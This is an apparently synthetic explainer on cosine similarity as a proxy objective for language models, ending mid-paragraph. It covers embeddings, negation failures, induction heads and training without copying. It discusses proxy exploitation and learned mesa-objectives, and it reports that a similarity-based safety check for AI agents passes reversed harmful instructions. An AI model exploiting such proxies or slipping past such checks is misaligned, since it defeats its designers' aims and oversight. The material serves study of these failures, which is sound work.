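# Proxy objectives that track accuracy in training but reward surface features of text: the case of cosine similarity

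## Background: predicting text, and measuring how similar two texts are

In artificial intelligence, a proxy objective is a measurable quantity that designers reward, or that a system works to raise, in place of what the designers want. Designers use proxies because they can rarely write down everything they want. A proxy is useful as long as it tracks the designers' aim, but it causes trouble once a system can raise it without serving that aim.

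Cosine similarity, a common score for how alike two texts are, is a simple example of a proxy objective. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns by predicting text. If its prompt contains worked examples, the right continuation will often resemble them, so a model could do well in training by favouring resemblance. But copying the examples' wording and layout also produces resemblance, so a model that favoured it could give worse answers on other material. This argument has several premises, any of which could fail, and checking them requires some knowledge of how these models learn and how the similarity score works.

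### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training then compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, the loss. In the notation of Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *When Mean CE Fails*, the loss at position t is

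ℓ(t) = −log q(x_t | x_<t)

where x_t is the token that follows, x_<t is everything before it, and q is the probability that the model gave. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the average of this loss over a very large body of text. Researchers call the average cross-entropy. Many of them report perplexity instead, which is the same quantity on an exponential scale.

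*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model reaches the lowest possible average loss when its probabilities match the real frequencies with which tokens follow one another. The formula has no term for truth, so if a thousand web pages give the same wrong date for a battle, a model gets a lower loss on those pages by predicting the wrong date.

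Next-token accuracy is a coarser measure, the fraction of positions at which the model's most probable token is the one that follows. Nikolić (2026) defines it formally in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*. Predicting the next token is harder than it sounds. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people predict web text one token at a time. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020.

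Loss and accuracy usually improve together. Shlegeris and colleagues also measured three models of increasing size on a different collection of text, and as perplexity fell from 29.3 to 17.8 to 12.5, accuracy rose from 48% to 55% to 58%. But the two measures can rank models differently, because loss depends on how much probability a model gives the right token, while accuracy depends only on whether that token is the model's top choice. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.51 each of ten times. Its accuracy is 100% and its average loss is 0.67. A second model gives the right token 0.99 nine times and 0.40 the tenth time, when it gives a wrong token 0.60. Its accuracy is lower, at 90%, but its average loss is also lower, at 0.10.

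*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) reports such a disagreement in practice. The researchers trained a small model to compute parity (whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones), saved a copy every 100 training steps, and tested all the copies. On strings of the lengths used in training (up to 16 digits), loss tracked accuracy closely, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 digits the correlation turned positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst losses. Loss was therefore a good proxy for accuracy at the training lengths but a poor way to choose a model for much longer strings.

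Averaging also means that loss can rise much faster than a model's failure rate, or fall while the model temporarily gets worse at a particular task. Guo and colleagues taught a small model 120 invented facts. Between the fifth and twelfth passes through the data, its mean loss on held-out questions rose by 60%, while its failure rate rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%. A few badly missed tokens pulled up the mean, but the typical token was still predicted almost perfectly. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports a case of falling loss in Pythia 160M, a small open model with published snapshots from throughout its training. The model's loss on a fixed sample of text fell at every snapshot tested, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Over the same period, its accuracy on one two-way choice task dropped below chance and then recovered.

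### Examples in the prompt

The prompt is the text that a model receives and then continues. One way to get a model to do a task is to put a few finished instances of it in the prompt and leave the last one open. A specimen from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, reads as follows when set one item to a line:

```
England: London
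Korea: Seoul
Japan:
```

The first two lines are in-context examples, and the third is the question. A capable model continues with "Tokyo", even though no instruction mentions capital cities.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made giving a model examples in its prompt widely known with GPT-3. They typically gave it 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit, and left its weights unchanged, so it could learn from the examples only while reading the prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

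Riechers and colleagues argue that this ability follows from the training alone. The loss has a separate term for each position in the text, and to minimize all of them, a model has to use whatever information the earlier tokens carry about the later ones. If the statistics of the text stay the same from one position to the next, a well-trained model's uncertainty cannot grow with more context, and it generally shrinks. The proof covers prompts drawn from the same kind of text as the training data. It does not cover unfamiliar kinds of examples, where a preference for resemblance could be harmful.

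A model's answers also depend on more than the task that the examples illustrate. Yang and colleagues used different prompts, some with examples and some with instructions, to ask Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, for the opposites of the same set of words. Accuracy varied between prompts by as much as a factor of four.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The usual way to put a number on how much a continuation resembles the examples starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. A typical embedding model uses a neural network to produce a list of numbers for each token, taking the surrounding tokens into account, then combines these lists, often by averaging, into a single list of fixed length (Baidya, 2026, *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*). The 24 embedding models compared in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) use between 384 and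 4,096 numbers per text. Developers usually train such models on pairs of texts, pulling the embeddings of similar texts together and pushing those of dissimilar texts apart.

What counts as similar therefore depends on the training pairs. Baidya points out that a model trained to place paraphrases together will not necessarily place a question near its correct long answer, because the two share few words.

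An embedding is a point in a space of many dimensions, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. For example, if a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling b to (8, 6) doubles both the dot product and the length of b, so the similarity is still 0.96. An arrow at right angles to a, such as (−4, 3), has a similarity of 0 with a, and the exact opposite of a, (−3, −4), has a similarity of −1.

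*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) calls cosine similarity the de facto standard for comparing texts. What a score means depends on what the numbers in the two lists represent. If each entry counts how often a given word occurs, "The film was good" and "The film was bad" score 0.75 because they share three of their four words, while "The film was good" and "I loved that movie" score 0 because they share none. Using embeddings instead of word counts should give the second pair a much higher score. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), which studies how closely workers' proposals match job posts, uses weighted word counts to detect literal reuse of the post and embeddings to detect similarity in meaning.

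Baidya describes cosine similarity between embeddings as a "proxy for semantic similarity", so the score measures similarity in meaning only indirectly. It is an even less direct measure of correctness, because a false sentence can be very close in meaning to a true one.

### Surface features

A surface feature is a property of wording, format, length or layout that can change while correctness stays the same. For example, "Tokyo" and "The capital city of Japan is Tokyo" differ in length, but both correctly answer the last line of the specimen. A reply to a question about the causes of a war can repeat the question's phrases or give the same facts in different words. The format can also vary, as in "Tokyo", "(b) Tokyo" and "Answer: Tokyo". Conversely, "Osaka" is wrong even though it has the same form as "London" and "Seoul", a single capitalised city name.

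Some scores are designed to measure only the form of a text. *Beyond surface form* (2025) rewrites transcripts of speech while trying to preserve their content. It measures the changes in form with BLEU, which counts matching runs of words, and chrF, which counts matching runs of characters, and it uses the cosine similarity of embeddings to check that the meaning has survived. But embeddings also reflect form, so their similarity does not measure meaning alone. Opitz and Michail found two popular models that place "2.5 meters" nearer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", and in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.98 after one was negated.

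### Targets, proxies and where proxies come from

Four terms keep the argument straight. The target is what someone really wants, in this case a correct continuation or answer. A proxy is a measurable quantity that goes with the target on some set of cases and that people, or a model, use or pursue in its place. The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the weights to improve, which for a language model is next-token prediction. A learned objective is a quantity that the trained model itself works to raise when it runs. (Papers on mesa-optimization, the possibility that training produces a system with an objective of its own, call these last two the base objective and the mesa-objective.)

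The training objective is a proxy for the target, so the two can differ, as the wrongly dated battle shows. A learned objective, if a model has one, may also differ from the training objective, since training only requires that pursuing it gives good predictions on the training text. People often quote Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a goal, when describing both gaps.

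Cosine similarity could become a proxy objective in two ways. The first is as a designed proxy, which a developer specifies explicitly. For example, a developer who wants good summaries might score each one by its cosine similarity to a summary written by a person, then train the model to score highly. The proxy may be a poor one, but anyone with the code can read the formula, compute the score for any text, and check whether the highest-scoring outputs are good.

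In the second case, nobody writes the proxy down, and the model learns it in training. Suppose that in the training text, a continuation that resembles earlier examples is usually the one that follows. Then changes to the weights that make the model favour such continuations will lower the loss, and training will tend to keep them. The learned proxy might be only a habit of copying, or it might be a learned objective in the full sense, since either would lower the loss.

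A learned proxy is harder to see, partly because it has no formula to read. A researcher who suspects that some of a model's weights compute a similarity must first find them among a very large collection of unlabelled numbers. Wherever the most similar continuation in the training text is also the correct one, a model that favours similarity and a model that works out the answer will write the same thing, so neither loss nor accuracy can distinguish them. A prompt on which the two models would answer differently can help, for instance one where every example ends in "yes" and the correct answer to the final question is "no". Even then, a "yes" would not prove that the model favours similarity, because a model that had only learned how such lists usually continue might also write it.

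## A worked example: choosing text by its similarity to the examples in the prompt

A prompt contains two in-context examples, "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo.", followed by the question "Spain:". From a short list of possible continuations, a system picks the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the embeddings of the example answers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how this works. Here, the first number represents surface form (how much a text looks like a short capitalised name) and the second represents topic (how much it has to do with countries and their capitals). The values below are made up to keep the arithmetic short.

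"Paris" and "Tokyo" both lie at (4, 3), so both arrows have length 5 and one calculation serves for both. The list for Spain contains "Madrid" at (1, 1) and "a sunny country" at (0, 1):

- Madrid: (4×1 + 3×1) / (5 × √2) = 7 / 7.07 = 0.99
- a sunny country: (4×0 + 3×1) / (5 × 1) = 3 / 5 = 0.60

The system correctly picks "Madrid". With similar lists it would also be right about Italy and Egypt, and someone who checked only countries like these would conclude that similarity to the examples is a good guide to correctness.

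### Two ways to get it wrong

Nauru, a Pacific island state, has no official capital. The right continuation, "has no official capital", is on topic but does not resemble "Paris" in form, so it lies at (0, 1). "Nauru City" has the right form but names no real place, so it lies at (1, 0).

| Question | Candidate | Position | Similarity | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Madrid | (1, 1) | 0.99 | yes |
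| Spain | a sunny country | (0, 1) | 0.60 | no |
| Nauru | has no official capital | (0, 1) | 0.60 | yes |
| Nauru | Nauru City | (1, 0) | 0.80 | no |
| Spain | Paris (copied) | (4, 3) | 1.00 | no |

The system picks "Nauru City". Choosing by similarity worked for Spain because nearly every country has a capital, usually with a short name. Nauru has no official capital, but the score can't reflect this because it measures only similarity to the examples.

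The last row of the table shows that choosing by similarity can fail even when the country is not unusual. The question is about Spain again, but the list now also includes "Paris", copied from the prompt. A copy has the same embedding as the original, so the angle between them is zero and the similarity is 1.00, which is higher than the score for "Madrid". Choosing "Paris" raises the score by 0.01 but replaces a right answer with a wrong one. This is a small example of proxy exploitation, which means raising the proxy in a way that lowers the target below where it started.

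A third example, of a country without a capital, might fix the Nauru case. Neither that nor a better embedding model would reliably prevent copying, because any text has a similarity of 1 with itself. If the examples differ from one another and the system averages its scores over them, a copy of one example scores below 1.00. The highest-scoring candidate is then the one nearest the middle of the examples, which could be a copy or just a very typical answer. A longer list of candidates is more likely to contain such a text, though how much more likely depends on how closely similarity tracks correctness.

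### What the score leaves out

The calculation doesn't use the word "Spain". "Lisbon" would also lie at about (1, 1) and score 0.99, so the system got Spain right only because the original list contained just one capital. Comparing whole lines, such as "Spain: Lisbon" with "France: Paris", would help only if the embedding recorded whether the city belongs to the country.

The result for Nauru also depends on how much the embedding model happens to weight form against topic. If every first number is halved, the examples move to (2, 3), "Nauru City" scores 0.55 and "has no official capital" scores 0.83. The right answer now wins, although nobody has learned anything new about Nauru. (The copy of "Paris" still scores 1.00.)

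Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that training can leave weights of this kind undetermined. They studied simple linear models of the sort that recommend films. Such a model learns two tables of numbers, A and B, and makes its predictions from their product, ABᵀ. The rows of B are the embeddings of the items. Now stretch or shrink each axis of A by some factor, and do the reverse to B. In symbols, for any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal,

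(AD)(D⁻¹Bᵀ) = ABᵀ

so every prediction stays exactly the same. The angles between the rows of B do change, however, and so do the cosine similarities between items.

Whether training rules this out depends on its regularization, a penalty that discourages large numbers. If the penalty applies to A and B separately, the similarities have only one solution. If it applies to their product, every D fits equally well. Steck and colleagues show that in the full-size version of the model, one choice of D gives every pair of different items a similarity of zero. They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items from five known groups, and found that different choices of D, none of them extreme, gave very different similarities between items.

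The proof covers only linear models, though Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. One remedy they propose is to train a model on cosine similarity itself. Models built to compare texts are trained in roughly this way, to give similar texts similar vectors, and the weighting of the axes may not be their main problem. When Opitz and Michail fitted better weights for comparing embeddings of physical measurements, agreement with the real distances between the measurements rose only from 33 to 36 out of a perfect 100. The weighting problem may be worse for the vectors inside a language model, because the model is trained to predict tokens, not to make its vectors comparable by angle.

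A word's frequency in the training text can also distort the angles. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that in BERT, a Google language model from 2018, cosine understates the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements.

### Negation and word order

Changing a single word can make a correct answer false, so a score that mostly tracks wording will often miss the difference. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a safety check in software for AI agents. The check compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity is below 0.60. One test instruction began "Withhold the study drug" and its altered version began "Administer the study drug", yet the pair scored 0.96. The check missed all 56 harmful changes that Frias tried, which all scored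 at least 0.83.

Frias's explanation is that people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In the test material, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, while full restatements shared about 6%. Frias compared close-worded reversals with freely worded restatements, using nine embedding setups on two tasks. In 13 of the 18 comparisons, every reversal outscored every restatement, which is about as bad a result as a score that ignored meaning would have produced.

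Embeddings do contain some information about negation. Frias also built pairs in which reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original. On these, the two strongest setups scored a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, while the setup in the deployed check stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. These are small tests by a single author, with ten pairs of each kind per task, but they suggest that the better models do detect a reversal and that differences in wording usually affect the score more. In an extreme case from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, the two long sentences scored 0.96 before one was negated and 0.98 after.

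In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on 29 embedding models. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph, and turns it back into text. For example, it can change "The snake bites the tiger" to "The tiger bites the snake", which has the same words but a different meaning. The test checked whether a model places the original closer to a paraphrase, such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", than to the altered sentence. The altered sentence scored at least as high as the paraphrase in 21% of these role swaps, 29% of negations and 31% of cases where the program replaced a word with its opposite.

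Li and colleagues tested 29 models on two sets of paraphrases, one close to the original wording (average word similarity 0.9) and one further from it (0.4). All the models did worse on the second set. The best model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.80, and the score of LaBSE, an older multilingual model, fell from 0.97 to 0.54. Much of the models' apparent skill on the first set therefore depended on the paraphrases being worded like the originals.

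Word order does affect cosine similarity somewhat. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports how the similarity changes when researchers shuffle a text. When they kept blocks of eight words together, it was about 0.9 for both BERT and T5, another Google model. When they shuffled every word, it fell to 0.72 for BERT and 0.73 for T5. When they instead averaged T5's context-free token vectors, it stayed near 0.90 throughout. Whether 0.73 is high depends on what unrelated texts score. In some models most embeddings point in roughly the same direction, so almost any two texts look similar. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether cosine is reliable for a given model.

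### What newer embedding models have changed

Newer models handle negation better, at least in English search. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with one query for each document. A model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Guessing scores 25%, but a model that ignores the negation tends to rank the same document first both times and so gets no credit. Among models that turn each text into a single embedding, scores ranged from 6.5% for DPR, an older model, to 39% for GritLM-7B, with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large at 22.6%.

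Models that read the query and the documents together did much better. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 77%, while people get essentially all of the pairs right. Part of the problem therefore seems to come from compressing each text into one vector before comparing it.

Van den Elsen and colleagues trained one embedding model further on these pairs, which raised its score from 11% to about 50%. The gains did not carry over to a second test of negation, and the model got worse at ordinary search, although choosing when to stop training based on both tasks reduced that decline. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also uses extra training, on sentences from a large language model that contrast in negation and hedging. *NSFL* (2026) corrects the scores without changing the embedding model. It takes the difference between a document's score for the negated query and its score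 for the plain one, then counts that difference twice. This improved results on the same benchmark by 19% to 25%, which is more evidence that the embeddings contain information about negation that the ordinary score underweights.

Outside English search, progress is less clear. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models place sentences in more than 275 languages nearer to their English translations or to altered versions of those translations. LaBSE was right 88% of the time, compared with 80% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much larger and more recent model, although Qwen3-Embedding-8B beat the smaller models in its own family. Many of the languages are rare, so the test also measures how much of each language a model has seen.

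Negation was the easiest change to detect in this test but among the hardest in Li and colleagues' test. This may be because Li and colleagues set the altered sentence against a paraphrase that shares fewer words with the original, whereas a Romansh sentence shares few words with either English version.

Opitz and Michail tested 24 models and found that in 19 of them, the similarity score for two numbers followed their spelling more closely than their values. One of the most extreme was Google's recent embeddinggemma-300m, whose scores had a correlation of 0.52 with shared characters and 0.03 with numerical closeness. They found no steady improvement from older models to newer ones.

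### The argument in six premises

So far similarity has been a designed proxy. The claim that a language model could learn the same proxy in training, and give worse answers because of it, rests on six premises:

1. In the training text, a continuation that resembles the earlier examples is more likely to be the right one.
2. Training builds into the model a computation that uses this resemblance.
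3. The computation works as an objective, so the model compares possible continuations and favours whichever resembles the examples most.
4. Surface features, more than meaning, determine what counts as resemblance.
5. Some of the continuations that the model could produce score high and are wrong.
6. Selection is strong enough to find them.

Resemblance and success do not always go together, even though Premise 1 sounds obvious for lists of capitals. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested the common belief that models do better on tasks that resemble their training text. When they translated an English task into other languages, the text became less similar to the mostly English training data and accuracy fell. Across a varied set of benchmark tasks, however, none of their similarity measures correlated significantly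 with accuracy. They also asked a model whether forum posts were posted before or after noon. These posts were about as similar to the training data as the posts in an easier task, but the model did no better than chance.

*Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2025) did find that texts with nearby embeddings tend to have similar training losses. Averaging the token vectors, ignoring their order, worked better for this than several ready-made embedding models. So similarity can indicate how hard a text is to predict. But both studies compare whole texts or datasets, while premise 1 is a narrower and more plausible claim about a continuation and the examples just before it.

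The evidence on negation, word order and numbers supports premise 4 for embedding models, but it is only indirect evidence about how a language model measures similarity. The language model's measure could be cruder, such as matching tokens, or more sensitive to meaning. Premise 5 is the easiest to accept, since a model can always repeat an earlier answer word for word, and that answer is wrong for most questions.

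A mere habit of copying requires only premises 1 and 2 and a mild form of premise 5, that the copied pattern gives a wrong answer on some prompts. A model with this habit might write "Nauru City" simply because a place name followed the colon in every earlier line. It need not compare alternatives or aim at anything, so premises 3 and 6 are unnecessary. Premise 4 affects what the mistakes look like. If the model copies wording and layout, its errors will repeat the examples' form, but a model that matched meaning could still answer "Lisbon" for Spain.

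The claim that a model pursues similarity as an objective also depends on premises 3 and 6. Experiments that measure copying in trained models therefore support premise 2 but don't settle premise 3. If a developer uses cosine similarity as a training reward, premises 1 to 3 are unnecessary, because the developer has directly supplied the pressure towards similarity.

The two possibilities also differ in what happens when a model can consider more candidate answers. A model acting out of habit makes the same mistakes however many candidates are available, because it never compares them. A model that pursued similarity could answer "Madrid" when it considered two candidates and "Paris" when it considered three.

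## How language models come to copy from their context

Premises 1 and 2 are that training rewards resemblance to earlier text, and that it therefore builds a computation that uses this resemblance. Much of the evidence concerns attention, the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

### Attention as a similarity-weighted average

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a stack of layers. The model keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer updates these lists. In a step called attention, each position takes in information from earlier positions. Each layer has several units, called heads, that do this in parallel.

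A head computes three lists of numbers from each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position t, it takes the dot product of t's query with the key of every position up to t, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

w_i = exp(q_t·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t·k_j / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a query. The head outputs the weighted average of the values, Σ w_i v_i. If the scaled dot products with three positions are 3, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the output consists mostly of the first position's value.

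The dot product of a query and a key is the cosine of the angle between them multiplied by both lengths, so it is close to cosine similarity, except that longer keys count for more. A bigger difference is that training sets the weights that produce queries and keys, so each head learns its own criterion for a match. One head may match identical tokens, another tokens on related topics, and another whichever token is one place to the left.

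Every transformer therefore computes similarities all the time, but this alone does not establish premise 2. The similarity determines which positions a head draws on, and what the model then writes depends on what it does with their values. (Some researchers interpret attention over examples as a step of gradient descent, which matters more for premise 3.)

### The induction circuit

The best-understood way that attention leads to copying is the induction circuit, which needs two heads in different layers. Suppose a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again. For simplicity, we can treat each word as one token.

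1. In an early layer, a previous-token head gives nearly all its weight to the position just before, and stores which token was there. The position of "Dursley" now holds the information that it follows "Mrs".
2. In a later layer, at the second "Mrs", an induction head has a query that matches the stored information "follows 'Mrs'". Most of its weight therefore goes to "Dursley". Researchers call this prefix matching.
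3. The induction head's output raises the probability of the token it has matched, so "Dursley" becomes a likely continuation.

The circuit continues "A B … A" with "B", whatever A and B are. It works even on random tokens, which researchers usually use to test for it.

In the prompt "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Spain:", the last token is a colon, and the earlier colons came before "Paris" and "Tokyo". An induction circuit alone would raise the probability of both wrong answers. Like the similarity score in the worked example, it does not use the word "Spain". A real model has other heads that can raise the probability of "Madrid", including some that match by meaning or copy whole units rather than single tokens, so the circuit makes a wrong answer more likely but does not determine the output.

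In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported that induction heads appear in a narrow window of training, just as models become better at using their context. They hypothesized that these heads, and therefore copying, underlie a wide range of in-context learning. Later studies found other heads that matter more for many tasks, such as "function vector" heads, which carry information about what the task is. The fact that induction heads and better use of context appear together does not show that one depends on the other, and testing this requires changing how the model is trained.

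### Training without the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models of 1 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They trained one with the ordinary loss. For the other, they dropped position j from the loss whenever the pair (x_{j−1}, x_j) had already occurred in the context, because an induction circuit could predict the second token of such a pair. The model still read these tokens, but predicting them did not improve its loss. They call the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

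The mask removed 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens, or 31.7%. A model could have predicted these tokens correctly by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same preceding token. This is good evidence for premise 1, though it leaves out the cases where copying would have predicted the wrong token.

After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model's loss on held-out text was 2.67 and the HAPAX model's was 3.76. A control model with the same number of positions removed at random reached 2.70, so the gap did not come from the HAPAX model having less to learn from. But the gap probably overstates the value of copying. The HAPAX model's training loss covered only tokens that did not complete a repeated pair, so the model could improve by learning to avoid repeats, which would hurt it on ordinary text.

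Two earlier attempts by Şahin and colleagues to suppress copying failed. In one, they kept the ordinary loss but added a penalty for prefix-matching attention. Prefix matching declined, but the model still copied by using a neighbouring position instead. In the other, they reset any head that began to match prefixes strongly, and a 160-million-parameter model developed about three times as many induction heads as usual. In both cases copying still lowered the loss, so the models learned to do it, as premise 2 predicts.

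HAPAX reduced copying. Şahin and colleagues gave the models 25 random tokens, repeated all but the last, and checked whether the models predicted the missing one. At step 5,000, the ordinary model was right 93.7% of the time, the control 93.5% and the HAPAX model 13.3%. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was still 66% below the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 80% on prefix matching at some point, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Of the ten HAPAX heads that matched prefixes best, six lowered the probability of the matched token.

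### Scoring tasks with the answer kept out of the prompt

Şahin and colleagues tested whether in-context learning depends on copying by comparing the HAPAX model with an ordinary model on 34 tasks. These tasks call for a new answer, such as naming a capital, translating a word or judging the sentiment of a sentence, and each prompt contained five examples. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the HAPAX model 19.5%, so the loss of copying seemed to do slight harm. The HAPAX model should have done much worse if in-context learning depended on copying.

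But many of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran a second test using only examples whose answers differed from the right one. The ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the HAPAX model rose to 22.1%.

| Task | Ordinary, any examples | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, any examples | HAPAX, answer excluded |
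|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 15.1% | 19.5% | 22.1% |
| Sentiment | 64.6% | 2.7% | 17.4% | 36.8% |
| Person to instrument | 23.9% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 30.7% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Translation (8 tasks) | 4.3% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 6.1% |

In the sentiment task, a model can get answers right on the first test just by copying labels. If the only labels are "positive" and "negative", in equal numbers, five random examples will almost always include the right one, and a model that repeats a label from the prompt without using the sentence will be right about half the time. In the second test, all five examples carry the wrong label, so repeating one always gives a wrong answer. The ordinary model scored 64.6% on the first test but only 2.7% on the second, far below what guessing would give, so most of its first score probably came from repeating labels.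 Its score for capitals did not fall, because one country's capital is rarely the answer for another.

A low score on the second test does not prove mindless copying, because five examples that all end in "negative" are a fair reason to expect a sixth. The test also favours any model that avoids repetition, which the HAPAX model's training encouraged. That model scored 17.4% on sentiment in the first test, well below chance, which is consistent with avoiding labels that appear in the prompt.

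Tasks where both tests give nearly the same score allow a fairer comparison, because repeated answers have little effect on the scores. The HAPAX model scored higher on these too, with 6.1% against 4.3% in translation and about 40% against 30% on four tasks involving word forms, synonyms and antonyms. A model can therefore learn tasks from examples without a strong copying circuit, contrary to the stronger reading of the 2022 hypothesis.

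The main comparison uses one random seed, so each kind of model was trained only once. Two more seeds, which Şahin and colleagues ran on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, showed similar trends. So did a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, where HAPAX led 25.2% to 23.0% in the first test and 30.3% to 18.4% in the second. But all of these models are small and weak by current standards, and copying could account for much less of a stronger model's score.

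Şahin and colleagues also tried a broader mask, which used cosine similarity to decide what counts as a copy. For example, "National" with a leading space and "National" without one are different tokens, but their embeddings have a similarity of 0.84, so a model could learn to copy from one to the other. The broader mask dropped a position if both tokens of its pair had a similarity above 0.3 with those of an earlier pair. This removed 52.5% of all tokens and cut accuracy on the random-token test by 89% relative to the ordinary model. Average scores on the 34 tasks also fell, to 10.9% and 12.8%. Because the low threshold also removed a lot of text unrelated to copying, we can't tell from this result how much near-copies help.

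### Similarity in meaning

An induction head of the basic kind matches identical tokens, not meanings. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined whether models' predictions also follow similarity in meaning. They used 1,418 snapshots of models at different stages of training, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and three different architectures. For tens of thousands of words in English sentences that were not in the training data, they compared the model's log-probability for the word with three simple quantities:

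- the word's frequency in a large body of text
- its n-gram probability, which is how often it follows the few words just before it (up to four)
- the cosine similarity between the word's embedding and the average embedding of the earlier words in the sentence

All the models went through the same phases. Early on, their predictions mostly followed word frequency. At the peak of this phase, the three quantities together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in log-probability across models. The weight of frequency then fell, though not to zero, and the weight of five-word sequences rose. Both changes were larger in larger models. The three quantities also came to explain less of the variation, but after the first steps of training they never explained less than half, even for the largest models.

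Word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity overlap, so their effects can't be cleanly separated. One version of the similarity score had a correlation of nearly 0.7 with word frequency, perhaps because rare words have poorer embeddings. But after Michaelov and colleagues accounted for frequency and five-word sequences, similarity still had a positive weight throughout training. The models gave words that fit the topic a higher probability than those two statistics would predict.

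This is expected if premise 1 holds for meaning as well as for exact repetition, since coherent text tends to stay on topic. It is weaker evidence for premise 2, because a model could favour on-topic words for many reasons without computing anything like a cosine. Michaelov and colleagues point out that nobody has directly shown that similarity plays a causal role. They also studied single sentences, so their results do not directly concern prompts with worked examples. However, they cite evidence that models trained on much more data still over-predict words related to the context, sometimes where those words are wrong.

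### How the choice of training examples affects copying

Ordinary text contains whatever repetition it happens to contain. When developers train a model further on prompts with worked examples, they can choose how closely the examples resemble the question. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, studied this choice with four open models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on translation from English. Each training prompt contained up to five examples, which they selected in one of three ways:

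- **Random:** examples drawn without regard to the sentence to be translated.
- **Similar:** the examples whose English sentences best matched it in wording.
- **Mixed:** half the prompts random, a quarter similar, and a quarter with one example chosen for similarity among random ones. A tenth of the random and similar prompts also received a paraphrase of the sentence together with its correct translation.

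The models trained on random examples gained little from having a very close example at test time. Those trained on similar examples used close ones well but usually did worse when there were none. Mixed training worked well in both cases.

To find out why, Malu and colleagues took three measurements during training. The first compares the model's output when the prompt contains random examples with its output when the prompt contains none. A close match means that the model is relying on what is stored in its weights. The second places a paraphrase of the sentence to be translated, along with its correct translation, among random examples and measures whether the output follows that matching example. The third, the copying probe, uses the same prompt but shuffles the translations so that none is paired with its own sentence. A model that matches inputs should now follow the wrong translation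 beside the paraphrase. The probe measures how closely the output resembles any of the other translations, since a close resemblance would suggest that the model copies regardless of the input.

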